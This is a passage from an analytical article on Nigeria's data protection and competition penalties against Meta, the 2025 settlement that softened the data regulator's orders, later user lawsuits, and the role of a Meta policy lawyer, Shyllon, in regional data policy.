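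Shyllon said the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to lower trade barriers between African countries, would bring the deep reforms that long-term growth requires, but that countries would lose much of the benefit if their trade policies did not match. Her main example was data. She said thirty-five African countries had different data regulations, while the European Union had only one. She called the free flow of data across the region essential to trade, and said data has no value until somebody uses it. She accepted that data needed protection, but warned that "a restricted data ecosystem would be a very big problem for Nigeria".

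There is a good case for common rules. A payments company in Lagos that wants customers in Accra and Nairobi has to satisfy three laws and three regulators, which a bank can afford more easily than a start-up. But common rules can be strict or lax, and the newspaper does not report which Shyllon wanted. The European law she held up as a model is strict. It allows data to move freely within the EU but restricts transfers out of it. If African countries did the same, it would help the Lagos company, but Meta also needs to move Africans' data to servers on other continents. Shyllon's quoted remarks cover only flows within the region.

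Two other appearances are known only from programme entries. One was at the 2024 West Africa Internet Governance Forum, where she was listed for a Meta workshop called "Discussion on Open AI". The title could refer to openly available AI models or to the company OpenAI, and there is no record of what she said.

At the Abuja conference in May 2025, Shyllon was on a panel about AI and privacy. NDPC's *Programme* lists the panellists by post, not name, but a press report by Nwosu confirms that she was the speaker from Meta. The others included Google's head of government affairs, an official from Dubai's financial centre and the founder of an African digital rights group. The question was how to encourage innovation while protecting individual rights, but the programme does not record anyone's answer. Fratta was also on the programme, to discuss open-source AI.

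The conference must have been a little awkward for both sides, because the Commission had ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million eleven weeks earlier and Meta was now suing the Commission.

### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

The Commission's order was one of three Nigerian penalties totalling more than $290 million, according to *Why Meta is in trouble in Nigeria* (Olarewaju and Tamvada, 2025). Meta denied the allegations and went to court.

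The Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission imposed the largest penalty, $220 million, in July 2024, after a 38-month investigation. According to *Client Alert ARCON Suit and FCCPC Order* (2024), a summary by the law firm Templars, the commission found, among other things, that Meta had transferred and shared Nigerians' personal data without authorisation, discriminated against them, and engaged in "tying and bundling", which means making people accept one thing to get another. The commission also ordered Meta to change its practices. *Nigeria*, an analysis by the free expression group ARTICLE 19, found the decision noteworthy because it explicitly linked data protection and other fundamental rights to competition.

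A three-member tribunal rejected Meta's appeal in April 2025, ruling that the regulator had acted lawfully and awarding it another $35,000 for the cost of the investigation, according to ITEdgeNews' *Nigerian tribunal upholds $220m fine against Meta over data privacy*. MFWA's *Meta threatens to exit Nigeria after $290m fine for 'violations'* reported that Meta then warned it might reconsider operating in Nigeria if regulation became "increasingly unfavourable".

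ARTICLE 19 and a group of mostly African media and rights organisations called this a threat. Their statement, *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (Press Council of South Africa, 2025), blamed the concentration of power over digital communications and asked governments to support more open and decentralised markets. If users had alternatives, a company's threat to leave would carry less weight with a regulator. Meta did not leave. By September 2026 it was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the consumer regulator, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

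Meta did better against the Advertising Regulatory Council, which had imposed a 60 billion naira penalty. In June 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos struck down the penalty because the council had exceeded its powers and denied Meta's Nigerian subsidiary a fair hearing, as Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reported.

### The data protection case

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's case against Meta is the closest to Shyllon's field. The commission began investigating in September 2023 and issued its final orders on 18 February 2025. It found that Meta had not obtained clear consent for behavioural advertising, in which a company chooses adverts for people by tracking what they do online. The case concerned more than 60 million Nigerians.

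Meta told the Federal High Court in Abuja that the Commission had denied it a fair hearing. In March 2025 the judge refused to suspend the orders while the case went on. On 3 October, the day he was due to rule, the two sides announced that they would settle. They signed an agreement on 30 October, and the court entered it as a judgment on 3 November.

The terms stayed out of public discussion for months. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), an investigation by the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, compared them with the original orders:

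| Commission's orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Get express consent for behavioural advertising | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
| Get the Commission's approval before sending data abroad | Have safeguards for transfers abroad |
| Stop collecting non-users' data from users | Not specifically addressed |
| Assess the impact of algorithms on human rights and democracy | Meet the law's requirements for impact assessments |
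| Link to videos about the dangers of unlawful data processing | Dropped |
| Give Nigerians opportunities similar to those of users in Europe and the US | Dropped |
| Pay $32.8 million | Pay the Commission's legal fees |

The most important change concerns consent. Under the original order, Meta would have had to ask each Nigerian user before profiling them for adverts. The new wording, "an appropriate lawful basis", lets Meta argue that it does not have to ask, for example because users have already accepted its terms of service. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the Commission gave up the right to bring new proceedings over the same matters.

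Reports conflict on how much of the $32.8 million Meta paid. PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million* reported that Meta paid in full, while Premium Times reported that Nigeria had written off the whole sum. The Commission's spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, then said that Meta had paid part of it and that joint projects would cover the rest, according to BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue*. The Commission's denial rules out full payment. Partial payment is possible, but the lawyer Olumide Babalola points out that neither the agreement nor the judgment requires any payment, and the Commission has not disclosed an amount.

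Dosekun defended the settlement as a way to correct bad practice without driving businesses away. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, replied that Nigerian law already required most of what Meta had promised. Tracy Keshi, of a Nigerian journalism and technology group, thought other large companies would learn they could negotiate their way out of penalties, but she credited the Commission with getting any commitments at all. An association of privacy lawyers threatened to sue, arguing that the Commission had no power to give up the money.

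The critics are right that Nigeria gave up a lot, but the Commission could have lost everything in court. Meta later defeated the advertising regulator on two grounds, one of which was its complaint about an unfair hearing, although the facts of that case were different.

The secrecy is harder to defend. The Model Law would give a public body 30 days to publish a new contract, and this agreement states that it has the force of a contract. Premium Times had to obtain certified copies and published the terms almost six months after the two sides signed.

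### The 2026 privacy campaign

In January and February 2026 the Commission and Meta ran a six-week privacy campaign on Facebook and Instagram, in English and local languages. According to Meta, the campaign encouraged Nigerians to use Facebook's privacy settings, encrypted messages, login alerts and two-factor authentication. The partners also worked on translating the Data Protection Act into local languages.

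These tools can stop a thief from taking over an account, but they do much less about the Commission's original complaint, which concerned what Meta itself does with the data. The Commission had first ordered videos about the dangers of unlawful data processing, made with schools and charities that it approved, but it got a campaign about Meta's own privacy features.

A two-year programme followed in June 2026. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Meta will support training for data protection officers, research, and awareness campaigns for vulnerable groups. The Commission says Meta agreed to this in the settlement, and that the deal does not limit the Commission's independent powers. The deal does limit those powers on the matters it settled, though not on new ones.

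### Users go to court

Babalola had argued that the settlement would make it harder for Meta's users to get redress. But in September 2026 the High Court of Lagos State ruled against Meta and for five users and a legal rights group, with Babalola as one of their lawyers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*.

Meta argued that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity. The judge disagreed, holding that people who accept general terms have not agreed to profiling for adverts. He also found that Meta had sent their data abroad unlawfully. The Commission had softened its demands on these two points, among others, a year earlier. The court gave Meta until 20 November to file an affidavit showing that its operations in Nigeria complied with the law.

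The applicants had asked for $200 million and won $100,000, and Meta can appeal. *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo* (Agbo, 2026) reports that another user lost a claim in Imo State the same month for lack of evidence. So Nigerians can enforce their privacy rights against Meta themselves, but they need good evidence and are unlikely to win much money.

No source records that Shyllon had a role in the penalties, the settlement, the lawsuits or the campaign. Anna Benckert, a senior Meta lawyer, signed the settlement with the Data Protection Commission, and another Meta lawyer, Adeniran Haastrup, swore the company's statement in the Lagos case. Sade Dada, Meta's head of public policy for English-speaking West Africa, spoke for the campaign. Given her job, Shyllon probably at least advised on some of this, but the sources don't show whether she did or what she advised.

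### Rights lawyers in company posts

Like Shyllon, Mazuba Haanyama, Meta's head of human rights policy for the same region, has a background in rights advocacy. IGF's *Ms. Mazuba Haanyama* describes her as a feminist activist with long experience in women's and LGBTI movements across Africa.

The best argument for taking such a job is that someone inside the company can object before a product launches, when it is easier to change. By contrast, the Data Protection Commission needed 17 months to investigate Meta and then spent most of another year in a dispute over its orders. A lawyer who knows African regulators may also see problems that engineers elsewhere would miss. For instance, an app that asks people to upload their contacts collects the phone numbers of people who never agreed to it. The Commission objected to Meta's collection of non-users' data, and a good adviser could have warned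 the company years earlier.

The recruitment notice describes an advisory job, analysing what new laws mean for Meta, with no authority over products. Such advisers are likely to have the least influence where privacy would cost Meta the most money. Meta earned €50.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land. A policy team might persuade the company to write a clearer notice or add a setting, but would struggle much more to persuade it to ask every user's permission before profiling them.

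The job also limits what a person can say in public. Someone who represents Meta at a conference gives the company's position, and the audience can't tell how much of it the speaker shares. Shyllon may have called for freer movement of data in Lagos because she believes in it, because it is Meta's position, or both. Her reputation may also help Meta, because officials who know her from the Model Law may listen to the company more sympathetically. This mainly benefits Meta unless she can bring the officials' concerns back and get something changed, which would benefit the public.

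To find out which it is, outsiders would need Meta's internal records of what the privacy team objected to and what the company did next. Those records would be hard to get, even under a law based on the Model Law.
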